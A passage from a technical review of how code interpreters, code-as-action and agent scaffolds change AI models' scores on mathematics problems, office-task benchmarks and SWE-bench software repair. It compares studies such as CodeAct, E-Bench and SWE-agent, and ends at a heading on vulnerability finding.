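Fatahi Bayat and colleagues were mainly interested in how the interpreter affected models' reasoning. They describe a failure they call tool-induced myopia, in which a model uses the tool correctly and the code runs without error, but the model gives a search or numerical check where an argument is needed. Using code for an exact calculation inside a full derivation doesn't count as tool-induced myopia.

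One example problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the product of one pair plus the product of another equals the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began by hand and found the set from 6 to 11, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script that checked every pairing for each starting number up to a limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7, and the model concluded that this "strongly suggests" there are no others. Its answer is correct, but the search can't rule out a solution beyond the limit.

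A short argument would have closed the gap in the proof. If the smallest number is n, the largest possible product of a pair is (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The sum of the other two products is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2. The product can equal the sum only if n² – 3n – 18 ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. A script that checks n from 1 to 6 needs this bound to complete a proof; otherwise it provides only evidence.

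The researchers used three measures of reasoning, only on problems with correct final answers. For the first, GPT-5 compared the solutions with and without the interpreter in random order, scored each for errors of logic, unsupported assumptions, poor strategy and faulty algebra, and picked the one with fewer errors. On average, it picked the solution without the interpreter in 52.4% of comparisons. For the second, GPT-5 measured the share of steps in a reference solution that were missing from the model's solution. This share rose from 46.2% without the interpreter to 48.8% with it. The third was the score from a small model trained to grade individual steps in mathematical solutions, which fell from 76.7% without the interpreter to 71.1% with it.

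These averages are modest, but the effect was clearer when the researchers sorted problems by the number of tool calls. The tool-free solution generally won more often as the calls increased, which they interpret as a sign that heavier tool use weakens reasoning. Problem difficulty could explain part of this pattern, since a model may run more code on the problems it finds hardest to reason through. GPT-5 also counted fewer arithmetic errors in solutions written with the interpreter but, for nearly all models, more errors of logic, assumption and strategy.

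These results rely heavily on GPT-5, which chose the problems, judged the pairs, counted the missing steps and sorted the errors, and was also one of the seven models tested. The researchers checked it against people only on the 40 questions about problem selection. Its verdicts were also uneven, favouring the tool versions of the two models that gained most in accuracy, Claude Opus 4 (in 58.6% of comparisons) and o4-mini (marginally). The step-grading model, by contrast, lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 77.9% to 57.8% when it used the interpreter. That grader is also questionable, since it gave its highest marks to the two GPT-4.1 models and its lowest to GPT-5, and the researchers acknowledge that such graders handle long reasoning poorly. The count of missing steps can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference.

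Two of the researchers also read ten solutions per model, chosen from those the automatic measures had flagged as most suspect, and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of 70 (54.3%). This confirms that the failure exists and that the measures can find it, but it doesn't show how common the failure is, because the researchers read only solutions the measures had already flagged.

Some of the loss seems to be habit, because instructions and training can reduce it. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution by reasoning, GPT-5 preferred its solutions to those of the ordinary tool version in 52.7% of comparisons. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it reached without tools. They then trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same results, one well argued and one that relied too much on code output. The trained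 model won 58.2% of comparisons against the ordinary tool version, with an accuracy of 27.6%. The step-grading score fell in both cases, from 85.9% to about 83%, so whether the solutions improved again depends on the grader.

### What a tool can still add

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues, according to The Decoder, that models increasingly rely on symbolic tools such as code interpreters to make up for the limits of pure language models. But an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who says that the model worked under the rules for human contestants, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A model can therefore solve hard mathematics problems by writing alone,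 at least those that people can solve in a few hours with pencil and paper.

Running code still gives a model an advantage on problems with too many cases to write out. Problem 15 has 387 million triples, so a model without an interpreter has to find the structure that makes the count manageable, while a model with one can count them without finding that structure first. The advantage grows when no such structure exists, but competition setters avoid such problems, so AIME scores will tend to understate the advantage.

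Final-answer benchmarks also don't measure well how much tools help a model check its work. With code, a model can substitute its result back into the equation or test a formula on the first hundred cases. Epoch found that Grok 4 caught some of its own mistakes but not all, so an independent check could catch others. Benchmarks score a correct guess the same as a verified result, but someone using a model on a problem with no answer key needs to know whether the answer has been verified.

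Numerical checks are often not enough for proofs. Epoch describes how Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel, attempted a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for a proof that one can always share out a ring of cupcakes so that every person is satisfied. The model misapplied a theorem from geometry and proved only that this is possible if the cupcakes can be cut, whereas the problem requires whole ones. The argument contained no calculation errors for a code interpreter to correct.

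A proof assistant such as Lean could have caught this error. The user writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Proof assistants would be most valuable in research mathematics, where readers can't easily tell a good proof from a bad one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, at least two of which had been open for years, and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A proof assistant would reduce that work, but someone would still have to check that the formal theorem matches the intended one. For example, if the formal theorem allowed fractions of a cupcake, the program would accept a proof of the wrong result.

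## What does a model gain by acting through code instead of fixed commands?

In the mathematics experiments the model had one tool, a Python interpreter. An agent that does office work may have dozens, such as one function that searches a calendar and another that books a room. Its developer can have the model use them through fixed tool calls or through code. In a fixed tool call, the model names a single function and its arguments, usually in JSON, a text format with labeled fields. With code as action, the model writes a program that calls the functions, loops over their results and branches on what it finds. Code usually saves turns and money, but its effect on scores depends largely on what the model could already run without it.

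### One request, handled both ways

Suppose a company allows $500 of expenses a month, and a manager asks an agent to message everyone in sales who has claimed more. The agent has three functions: `list_staff`, `get_claims` and `send_message`. Sales has 12 people, and three of them are over the limit. (The example is invented.)

With fixed calls made one at a time, the model needs 17 turns: one to list the staff, 12 to fetch each person's claims, three to send messages and one to report back. All 12 sets of claims enter the prompt, and the scaffold sends them to the model again on every later turn. The model also adds up the amounts in text. Many models can request several independent calls in one turn, which cuts the turns to four, but the model still writes out 16 calls and does the sums itself.

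With code as action, the model writes one program:

```python
for person in list_staff("sales"):
    total = sum(c["amount"] for c in get_claims(person))
    if total > 500:
        send_message(person, f"Your claims total ${total}.")
        print(person, total)
```

The program makes the same 16 calls, but the model needs only two turns, one to write the program and one to report the result. Python does the sums, and only the three printed lines enter the prompt.

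The program also has two weaknesses. The model has to get the field name `amount` right before it has read any claims, and the program sends the messages before the model has read any totals. A more careful approach is to print the totals first and send the messages with a second program, which takes three turns.

### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as CodeAct. PAL had used Python to work out an answer, whereas in CodeAct every action in the agent loop is a piece of Python. The researchers compared CodeAct with calls written in JSON and in a set text format, using 17 models of that period.

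The first test used API-Bank, a set of tasks that each need only one call, so loops and branches could not help. Python was about as good as the other formats or better for most models. The largest differences were among open models, which had seen a lot of code in training but little JSON of this kind. Llama-2-13b, for example, got 38.1% of the calls right in Python and 8.5% in JSON.

Their main test, M³ToolEval, has 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing, most of which need several tools. Each model had up to ten turns per task and saw no solved examples. The table shows five of the stronger models, with the average number of turns in brackets.

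| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% (5.5) | 52.4% (7.6) | 53.7% (7.7) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% (6.6) | 56.1% (7.6) | 45.1% (8.0) |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% (7.2) | 39.0% (8.3) | 29.3% (8.5) |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 51.2% (7.0) | 26.8% (8.8) | 20.7% (9.2) |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% (8.8) | 31.7% (8.6) | 24.4% (8.9) |

Python had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, including two three-way ties, one of them at a success rate of zero. The newer GPT-4 solved 17 more tasks with Python than with text calls.

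The average number of turns partly reflects the success rate, because a task that the model never solves runs to the limit of ten. The newer GPT-4 needed about 4 turns per solved task with Python and about 5.4 with JSON, so Python did save turns. But the turn limit may also have inflated the gain in success, since a format that needs more turns is more likely to reach it. The comparison also combines two changes, because only the Python version let the model combine calls and gave it an interpreter for other calculations.

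Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, came closer to testing the format alone. They gave 14 newer models 309 tasks in which the score depends only on calling the right functions with the right arguments. The models averaged 78.6% with JSON and 77.0% with Python. Python's average was lower because of three OpenAI models that lost 20 to 27 points with it, mostly by writing line breaks in a form that made the scripts fail. The other eleven scored the same or better with Python and gained about 4 points on average.

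The format made a much larger difference when a task needed very many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 listed every required call in JSON for tasks of up to 70 calls, but never for tasks of 100. It could complete the 100-call tasks in Python, since a loop over 100 items is as short as a loop over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol did not have this problem with JSON. The functions in this study only returned their own arguments, so the scores do not measure how well a model uses real results.

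### E-Bench, with and without a code tool

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with functions that return real data and change it. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, built simulated versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner, with 323 tasks such as finding the earliest hour when four colleagues are free and booking the smallest room that fits them. They ran 11 models on these tasks under two conditions. In one, a model could only make fixed calls to the product's functions. In the other, it could also run Python code that called the same functions but could not read the database directly. An attempt succeeded only if the final database exactly matched the expected one.

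Code raised the average success rate from 54.6% to 63.9%, a tool gain of 9.3 points, and every model improved. The gains ranged from 3.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 19.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1% and took first place from Kimi K3. (For Gemini 3.5 Flash with code, the cost table gives 59.1% instead of 62.5%. It matches the model's score on a smaller set of 265 tasks, so it is probably a mix-up.)

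With code, models wrote an average of 15.9 calls per task instead of 60.4, and took 9.9 turns instead of 14.9. Turns fell less because models already made about four fixed calls per turn. The call count excludes calls made inside a program, so it measures how much the model had to write and read, and the product's functions may have run just as often. The average cost of a task still fell from $3.40 to $0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from $1.79 to $0.48 for GPT-5.5.

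Zheng and colleagues also sorted the tasks by what they require. Many tasks appear in several rows.

| What the task requires | Tasks | Without code | With code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items that meet several conditions | 72 | 51.9% | 62.5% | 10.6 |
| Fetching all the relevant data before acting | 197 | 53.6% | 63.7% | 10.1 |
| Counting, ranking or adding up | 159 | 52.9% | 62.3% | 9.4 |
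| Carrying a change through to related records | 106 | 60.1% | 68.9% | 8.8 |
| Using earlier results in later steps | 207 | 54.1% | 62.8% | 8.7 |
| Judging exact limits, such as capacity or free time | 144 | 57.4% | 64.9% | 7.5 |

The researchers conclude that code helps more with computation than with reasoning. The order of the rows is consistent with that, but the top and bottom rows are only 3 points apart, and the rows overlap, which makes the contrast less clear.

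One failed task shows a kind of error that running code would not fix. A player asked for a close friend to be marked as a favorite and for inactive friends to be deleted. The model Hy3 made 46 calls and found the right people, but it misread a field name and recorded that the friend had marked the player as a favorite. It later set the correct field without clearing the wrong one, and the attempt failed.

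E-Bench's design somewhat favors code. A language model that could run code wrote the tasks, and the researchers deliberately included some that need more computation than a single function provides. They also dropped tasks that a weak model solved easily. A 9-point gain is therefore good evidence that code helps with work involving many records, but weaker evidence that it helps with office work in general.

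How well code as action works also depends on what the model knows about its tools, as the `amount` field showed. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) measured this with three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated company. MCP is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 85.7% with fixed calls to 99.2% with code, and Nemotron-3-Nano's rose from 36.1% to 55.5%. Gemma-4-26B's rose from 86.6% to 89.1%, which could be due to chance.

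In these runs the model could read a short description of what each function returns. When Rai removed the descriptions, Qwen's score hardly changed, but Gemma's fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their scores with fixed calls. With fixed calls a model sees a result before it has to use it, so a missing description matters less.

### Three tool sets for Claude Code and Codex

E-Bench gave models a way to run code that they had lacked. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested agents that could run code in every condition. They used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and gave each of them three tool sets:

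- the default set, which includes a shell and special tools for searching, reading and editing files
- a shell and tools for reading and searching, without the editing tools
- a single tool that runs Python and shell code and keeps its variables from one call to the next

The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as processing data or training a small model, and on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports. Each agent attempted every task three times with each tool set. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

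| Agent and tasks | Pass rate, in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computation | 0.0 | –24.6% |
| Codex, computation | +2.5 | –6.7% (could be chance) |
| Claude Code, repair | –1.7 | +14.4% (could be chance) |
| Codex, repair | +0.3 | –19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is distinguishable from chance. Each row covers only about 100 tasks, so the study could have missed a gain of a point or two, but not one as large as the gains in CodeAct.

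Costs fell for Codex and rose for Claude Code because the agents work differently. On repairs, Codex with the single tool put several look-ups into one script and printed only the parts it needed, so it read about a quarter less text. Claude Code had to write a Python script for every edit, where the default set needs only a short editing command, and it produced 40% more text. Most of its extra cost came from repairs that failed. Counting only repairs that succeeded with all three tool sets, the extra cost was 4.1% instead of 14.4%.

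Codex has no setting to turn off its editing tool, so the researchers instructed the model not to use it. The model almost always complied, but the Codex results depend on that compliance.

### Any execution, or a better way to use it

Both agents in this study had a shell throughout, and the experiment changed only how convenient it was to use. The small differences between tool sets therefore do not show that running code adds little. The large gains come from comparisons in which one side could not run its own programs.

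Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in one experiment in *Is Bash All You Need?* They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on office tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work. The scores include partial credit.

| What the model could use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
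|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools only | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that can call only those tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and fixed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

Replacing the fixed tools with a shell added 22 to 25 points on TheAgentCompany and 5 to 7 on APEX-Agents. Once a model had the shell, adding the fixed tools made no detectable difference. Programs that could call only the fixed tools did better than direct calls in just one of four comparisons. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to run any command, including ones nobody had prepared for the task, and little came from loops and branches.

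The second row seems to conflict with E-Bench, where programs limited to the product's functions did raise scores. The amount of repetition probably explains much of the difference. With fixed tools, the models made about 60 calls per task on E-Bench, while a typical task in Mak and colleagues' study took 13 or 14. On APEX-Agents, the restricted programs did score higher than direct calls on the tasks that needed the most calls, though the evidence is weak.

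The size of the shell's advantage also depends on how good the fixed tools are. TheAgentCompany comes without any, so the researchers wrote 60, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) separately compared agents on three business platforms and found that those with fixed tools generally did worse than both those with a command line and those that operated a web browser. This makes it less likely that the 60 tools were unusually poor.

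A better interface can still raise scores for some models. In 2024 the repair agent SWE-agent scored 10.7 points higher with specially designed commands than with a plain shell. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a full set of tools raised a Mistral model's success on SWE-bench by 23.2% compared with a shell alone. The Mistral model ended 32.8% of its repair attempts without editing a file when it had only the shell, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set. The larger Nemotron-3 550B did slightly better with only the shell, at about half the cost.

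## How much do agents add in repairing real software?

The repair agents in the last comparisons could all run code, though in different ways. Measuring what an agent adds requires comparing it with the same model writing a fix as text. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of 2024, solved about 3% of one set of real bug reports by writing fixes as text and 18% as an agent. Later studies disagree about how well a model can do by writing alone. One found that a model without tools beat the agents, and another found a model that solved nothing unless it worked as an agent.

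### A bug report, a repository and hidden tests

Most of the evidence comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and required at least one to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

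In each task the model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository, which is the project's whole code before the fix. An average repository has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The programmer's fix edited about 33 lines, usually in one or two files. In one example, a function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, classifies equations by checking the coefficients but not whether all the powers are the same. An agent added the missing check by replacing four lines in a 3,093-line file.

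The model never sees the tests. The evaluator applies the model's change to the code and runs the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, plus a median of 51 others that check whether existing features still work. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Two smaller versions of the benchmark are common. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the more self-contained tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people checked by hand (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

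### Fetching the files once

No model in 2023 could read 438,000 lines at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to rank the files by the words they shared with the issue. They put as many of the top files into the prompt as would fit. The model then wrote one patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. It could not open another file or run anything, so this method serves as the tool-free baseline.

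The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. The researchers also varied the code it received:

| Code in the prompt | Tasks solved by Claude 2 |
|---|---|
| Files from the search, up to 13,000 tokens | 1.96% |
| Files from the search, up to 27,000 tokens | 1.87% |
| Files from the search, up to 50,000 tokens | 1.22% |
| Exactly the files that the programmer edited | 4.8% |
| Those files, cut down to the code around the edits | 5.9% |

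A longer prompt was more likely to include the right files, but the score fell. The search found every file that needed a change in 26% of tasks at 13,000 tokens and in 46% at 50,000 tokens. Finding the files was only part of the difficulty, since Claude 2 still failed 95% of the tasks when given the right files.

Many attempts failed before any test ran. A patch has to quote the existing code and give line numbers in an exact format, and only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code.

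### The same model as an agent

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark as an agent and 1.31% with retrieval, a gain of 11.2 percentage points. Subtracting Claude 2's baseline of 1.96% from the agent's score instead gives 10.5 points, but that compares different models. The two estimates are close only because Claude 2 and GPT-4 Turbo had similar baselines.

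SWE-agent gives the model a Linux shell and a few special commands. One searches the repository and lists at most 50 results. Another shows a file 100 lines at a time. An editing command replaces a range of lines, shows the result, and rejects the edit if it introduces a syntax error. The researchers tested these commands against a plain shell on SWE-bench Lite:

| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
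|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one patch | 2.67% | 4.33% |
| Plain shell, no worked example in the prompt | 7.33% | – |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.00% | – |
| SWE-agent, with a worked example | 18.00% | 13.00% |

GPT-4 Turbo went from 8 solved tasks to 33 with the shell, a gain of 8.3 percentage points, and to 54 with the special commands, a further 7.0 points. The SWE-agent paper highlights a 10.7-point advantage over a plain shell, but that shell agent did not have the worked example. If neither agent has the example, the difference is about 9 points. Claude 3 Opus gained 8.7 points in all, a little over half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, for which the researchers had designed the commands. With GPT-4 Turbo, the average solved task cost $0.13 using retrieval and $1.67 using SWE-agent.

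The 8.3-point gain from the shell combines several changes. The agent can look for files, run code and revise its work, and it no longer has to write a patch, because the evaluator's software generates one from the files the agent has edited. This last change may matter a great deal. On SWE-bench Lite, only 29.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's retrieval patches could be applied to the code, and about 9% of those solved the task. If all its patches could have been applied and had succeeded at the same rate, retrieval would have scored 9%, only 2 points below the shell. That is probably an overestimate, since a model is likely to write valid patches more often for easy tasks. Still, some of the apparent gain from running code may come from avoiding a difficult file format.

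The ablations of SWE-agent also suggest that editing tools matter. Without the editing command the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%, and without the syntax check it fell to 15.0%. With a search command that showed matches one at a time, the agent scored 12.0%, worse than with no search command (15.7%), because the model looked through every match until it ran out of budget or context. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines cut the score to 12.7%.

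The model typically began by writing a short script to reproduce the bug or by searching for the code responsible. After about the fifth turn, it mostly alternated between editing and running Python. Running the script shows the model whether it has fixed the bug it reproduced, but the hidden tests can cover cases that the script doesn't. About half of the failed runs ended with a fix that was wrong or too narrow.

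### A scaffold of about 100 lines

Mini-swe-agent is a later, much simpler agent from the team that built SWE-agent. According to the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the agent itself takes about 100 lines of Python, with a little more code to connect it to a model and an environment. It has a shell and no special commands. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it.

That score can't be compared with SWE-agent's 18%, which came from a different model on different tasks. It also doesn't show how much special commands would help Gemini 3 Pro, though no interface could add more than the remaining 26 points. The SWE-bench team now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent for its Bash Only leaderboard, so that differences in score reflect the models and not their scaffolds.

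One scaffold for all models doesn't treat them all equally, however. OpenAI published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, and the model got 26% on the leaderboard. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, found in the leaderboard's logs that the model had called an editing tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. He then built a scaffold for the smaller gpt-oss-20b with the tools and message format that OpenAI had used in training. It scored 60.4%, almost exactly the published 60.7%. A low score in a shared scaffold can therefore mean that the model learned to work with other tools. (How much evaluators can gain by tuning a scaffold is a question of its own.)

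### A tool-free model that beat the agents, and one that scored zero

By 2025 some models could take in an entire repository, which allowed a much stronger baseline without tools. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) put the code into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts 2 million tokens, and asked for a fix. Most repositories in SWE-bench Verified were still too long, so the researchers removed comments, tests and non-Python files, then had the model rank the remaining files by name and dropped the least relevant. This kept the files that needed changes in 98.8% of tasks.

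They compared this method with two existing systems. Agentless finds the relevant code, writes fixes and tests them, always in that order. CodeAct, an agent from the open-source project OpenHands, decides its own steps.

| Model | Code in the prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% (six files, which Gemini 1.5 Pro chose) | 45.2% | 58.0% |

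The two Gemini rows show no gain from an agent loop in software repair, but Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. They ran GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, on 100 tasks from the same benchmark. It solved 31 when run in mini-SWE-agent. It solved none when given 64,000 tokens of code that always included the right files and asked for a patch in one pass. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% in one pass, but the researchers did not run it as an agent.

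The studies differ in at least five ways, and most of them favored Gemini.

Google built Gemini 1.5 Pro for very long prompts, while GPT-5-nano is a small model whose main advantage is its low price. Jiang and colleagues also found large differences between models. On 100 tasks, with one patch per task and no selection, their method solved 51% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 24% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15% with MiniMax-Text-01.

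Jiang and colleagues prompted the model to repeat the relevant code and then reason step by step toward the fix. When they removed the instruction to reason, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on those 100 tasks fell from 32% to 9%. That 23-point drop is larger than the whole gain from SWE-agent in 2024. A reasoning model such as GPT-5-nano probably depends less on the instruction, so the prompt is unlikely to explain much of the zero.

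**The patch format.** This is probably the main reason for the zero. Raju and colleagues found patches with wrong line numbers and patches for files that did not exist. They asked for the standard format, in which a small fix looks like this (the example is invented):

```
--- a/claims.py
+++ b/claims.py
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@ def total(claims):
     result = 0
-    for c in claims[1:]:
+    for c in claims:
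         result += c.amount
```

The third line gives the position and length of the passage before and after the change. A model that only writes has to get these numbers right without a program to count the lines. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini write the old code and the new code instead, and let a program find the place:

```
claims.py
SEARCH:      for c in claims[1:]:
REPLACE:     for c in claims:
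```

The way a system reads a model's output can substantially change its score. Agentless scored 11% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 32% after researchers corrected this step.

Long prompts seem to hurt performance. Jiang and colleagues gained 5 points by removing comments, which cut the average repository from about 2 million to 1.4 million tokens. But Gemini did far better with a million tokens or more than GPT-5-nano did with 64,000, so length alone can't account for the difference. Raju and colleagues also found that an agent's whole conversation usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so an agent hardly needs a long prompt.

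GPT-5-nano had one attempt at each task. Gemini wrote eight patches for each task, and a program ran tests on them and picked one by vote. Gemini's 38% is therefore not a purely text-only score, although Gemini never saw the test results. Its 32% without selection is closer to one, but covers only 100 tasks.

Raju and colleagues conclude that current models can't repair a large program in one pass, but the Gemini results contradict that as a general claim. GPT-5-nano's score of zero is from one small model using one format, and the 31-point gap overstates what an agent adds for a model given a better prompt and an easier format. Jiang and colleagues' comparison is also biased, because they adapted Agentless to Gemini but changed CodeAct's design only by turning off web browsing. The CodeAct scores for the two newer models come from published results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger programmer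 than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent beat the method without a loop by 9.4 points, even though that method had tests to choose among its patches.

Even the same model can score very differently across studies. Raju and colleagues cite LongSWE-bench, a benchmark similar to their own, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 22% in one pass, less than half its score in Jiang and colleagues' study. The measured gain from an agent therefore depends on how much work went into the tool-free baseline.

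### Running code when there is nothing to search

Repairing a repository requires both finding the right code and writing the fix. Competition programming tests the writing without the search, because each problem fits on a page and the answer is one short program. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for both models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, with and without a terminal for running code. Each model can reason with low, medium or high effort before answering.

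| Model | Effort | Without terminal | With terminal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 1595 | 1653 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 2205 | 2365 | 160 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 2463 | 2622 | 159 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 1366 | 1251 | –115 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 1998 | 2064 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 2230 | 2516 | 286 |

These are Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and not percentages. A difference of D points means that the stronger player's odds of beating the weaker one are

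10^(D/400)

At high effort, gpt-oss-120b gained 159 points from having a terminal, so the version with a terminal would beat the version without one about 71% of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, which gained 286 points, the figure is about 84%.

With a terminal, a model in a programming contest can run its program on the sample input, compare its output with that of a slow but simple solution, and time it on a large case. The model also gets more turns to think, and the ratings don't show how much of any gain comes from those turns rather than from running code. Testing the model with a placebo tool that returns nothing useful could help separate the two effects.

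At low effort, gpt-oss-20b did worse with the terminal. In mathematics, by contrast, low effort went with the largest gains. On AIME 2025 the two models gained 22.5 and 20.4 points from tools at low effort, and 5.4 and 7.0 at high effort, where they were already close to the maximum. One possible explanation is that a few lines of Python can finish an AIME calculation, while a contest program needs several rounds of testing and correction, which a model at low effort may cut short.

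OpenAI also plots o4-mini with a terminal (2719) next to o3-mini without one (2073), which again changes both the model and its access to a tool. Even without a terminal, gpt-oss-120b rated 390 points above o3-mini.

### Hiding the results of running code

Researchers can also keep the agent and remove only the feedback it gets from running code. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on 300 tasks of a different kind. Each task starts from a known security flaw and its fix. The agent must write a checker, a program that finds this type of flaw by reading code without running it. The checker must report the flawed version but not the fixed one, without raising too many false alarms elsewhere in the project.

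The best of 21 combinations of model and scaffold solved 45.3% of the tasks. For the ablation the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a scaffold called OpenCode:

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Checkers that compiled | Checkers that told the two versions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 39.7% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Results of running code hidden | 13.3% | 67.3% | 41.7% |
| No library of instructions and examples | 8.3% | 79.3% | 52.7% |
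| One answer, no tools | 0.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Hiding the feedback lowered the success rate by 26 points, or about 79 of the 300 tasks. The agent could still read the code and the instructions, and its successful runs took nearly as many turns as before, so a shorter loop alone does not explain the drop. Without feedback, a third of the checkers failed to compile, an error the model would have seen at once in the compiler's message.

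The library of written instructions mattered at least as much as the feedback. Without the library, the agent could still compile and test its checkers but solved only 25 tasks. Running code shows a model that its checker is wrong, but not how a specialized analysis program works.

He and colleagues warn that the complete agent's scores came from an earlier run under different conditions, so removing parts of the agent may not explain all of each gap. The one-answer baseline is also weak, as GPT-5-nano's was, because 237 of its 300 submissions were invalid or incomplete. The drop from 39.7% to 13.3% is too large to dismiss, but exactly how many points feedback adds is uncertain.

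### SWE-bench Verified and Pro in 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixes every bug correctly but in its own way might score no more than about 84%.

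The other problem is that the fixes are public. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized some of the programmers' fixes. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing tasks from before and after that year, and found little difference for most models. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in the matter, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better.

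Both flaws can make the measured gain from an agent look smaller than it would be on new bugs with sound tests. A model that learned a fix in training can write it out without opening a file, which raises the tool-free baseline. Faulty tests limit how high the agent can score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes it as a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. But like Verified, Pro takes its tasks from the history of existing projects. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it has since put Pro through a review like the one that led it to stop using Verified.

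The 57-point rise on Pro compares successive models, all working as agents. The SWE-bench website likewise now shows Verified scores by default for models in mini-SWE-agent, with no column for models without tools. To measure what an agent adds to a 2026 model, an evaluator would have to run the tool-free baseline separately, with a good prompt and a patch format that is easy to write.

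## How much do tools add to finding software vulnerabilities?

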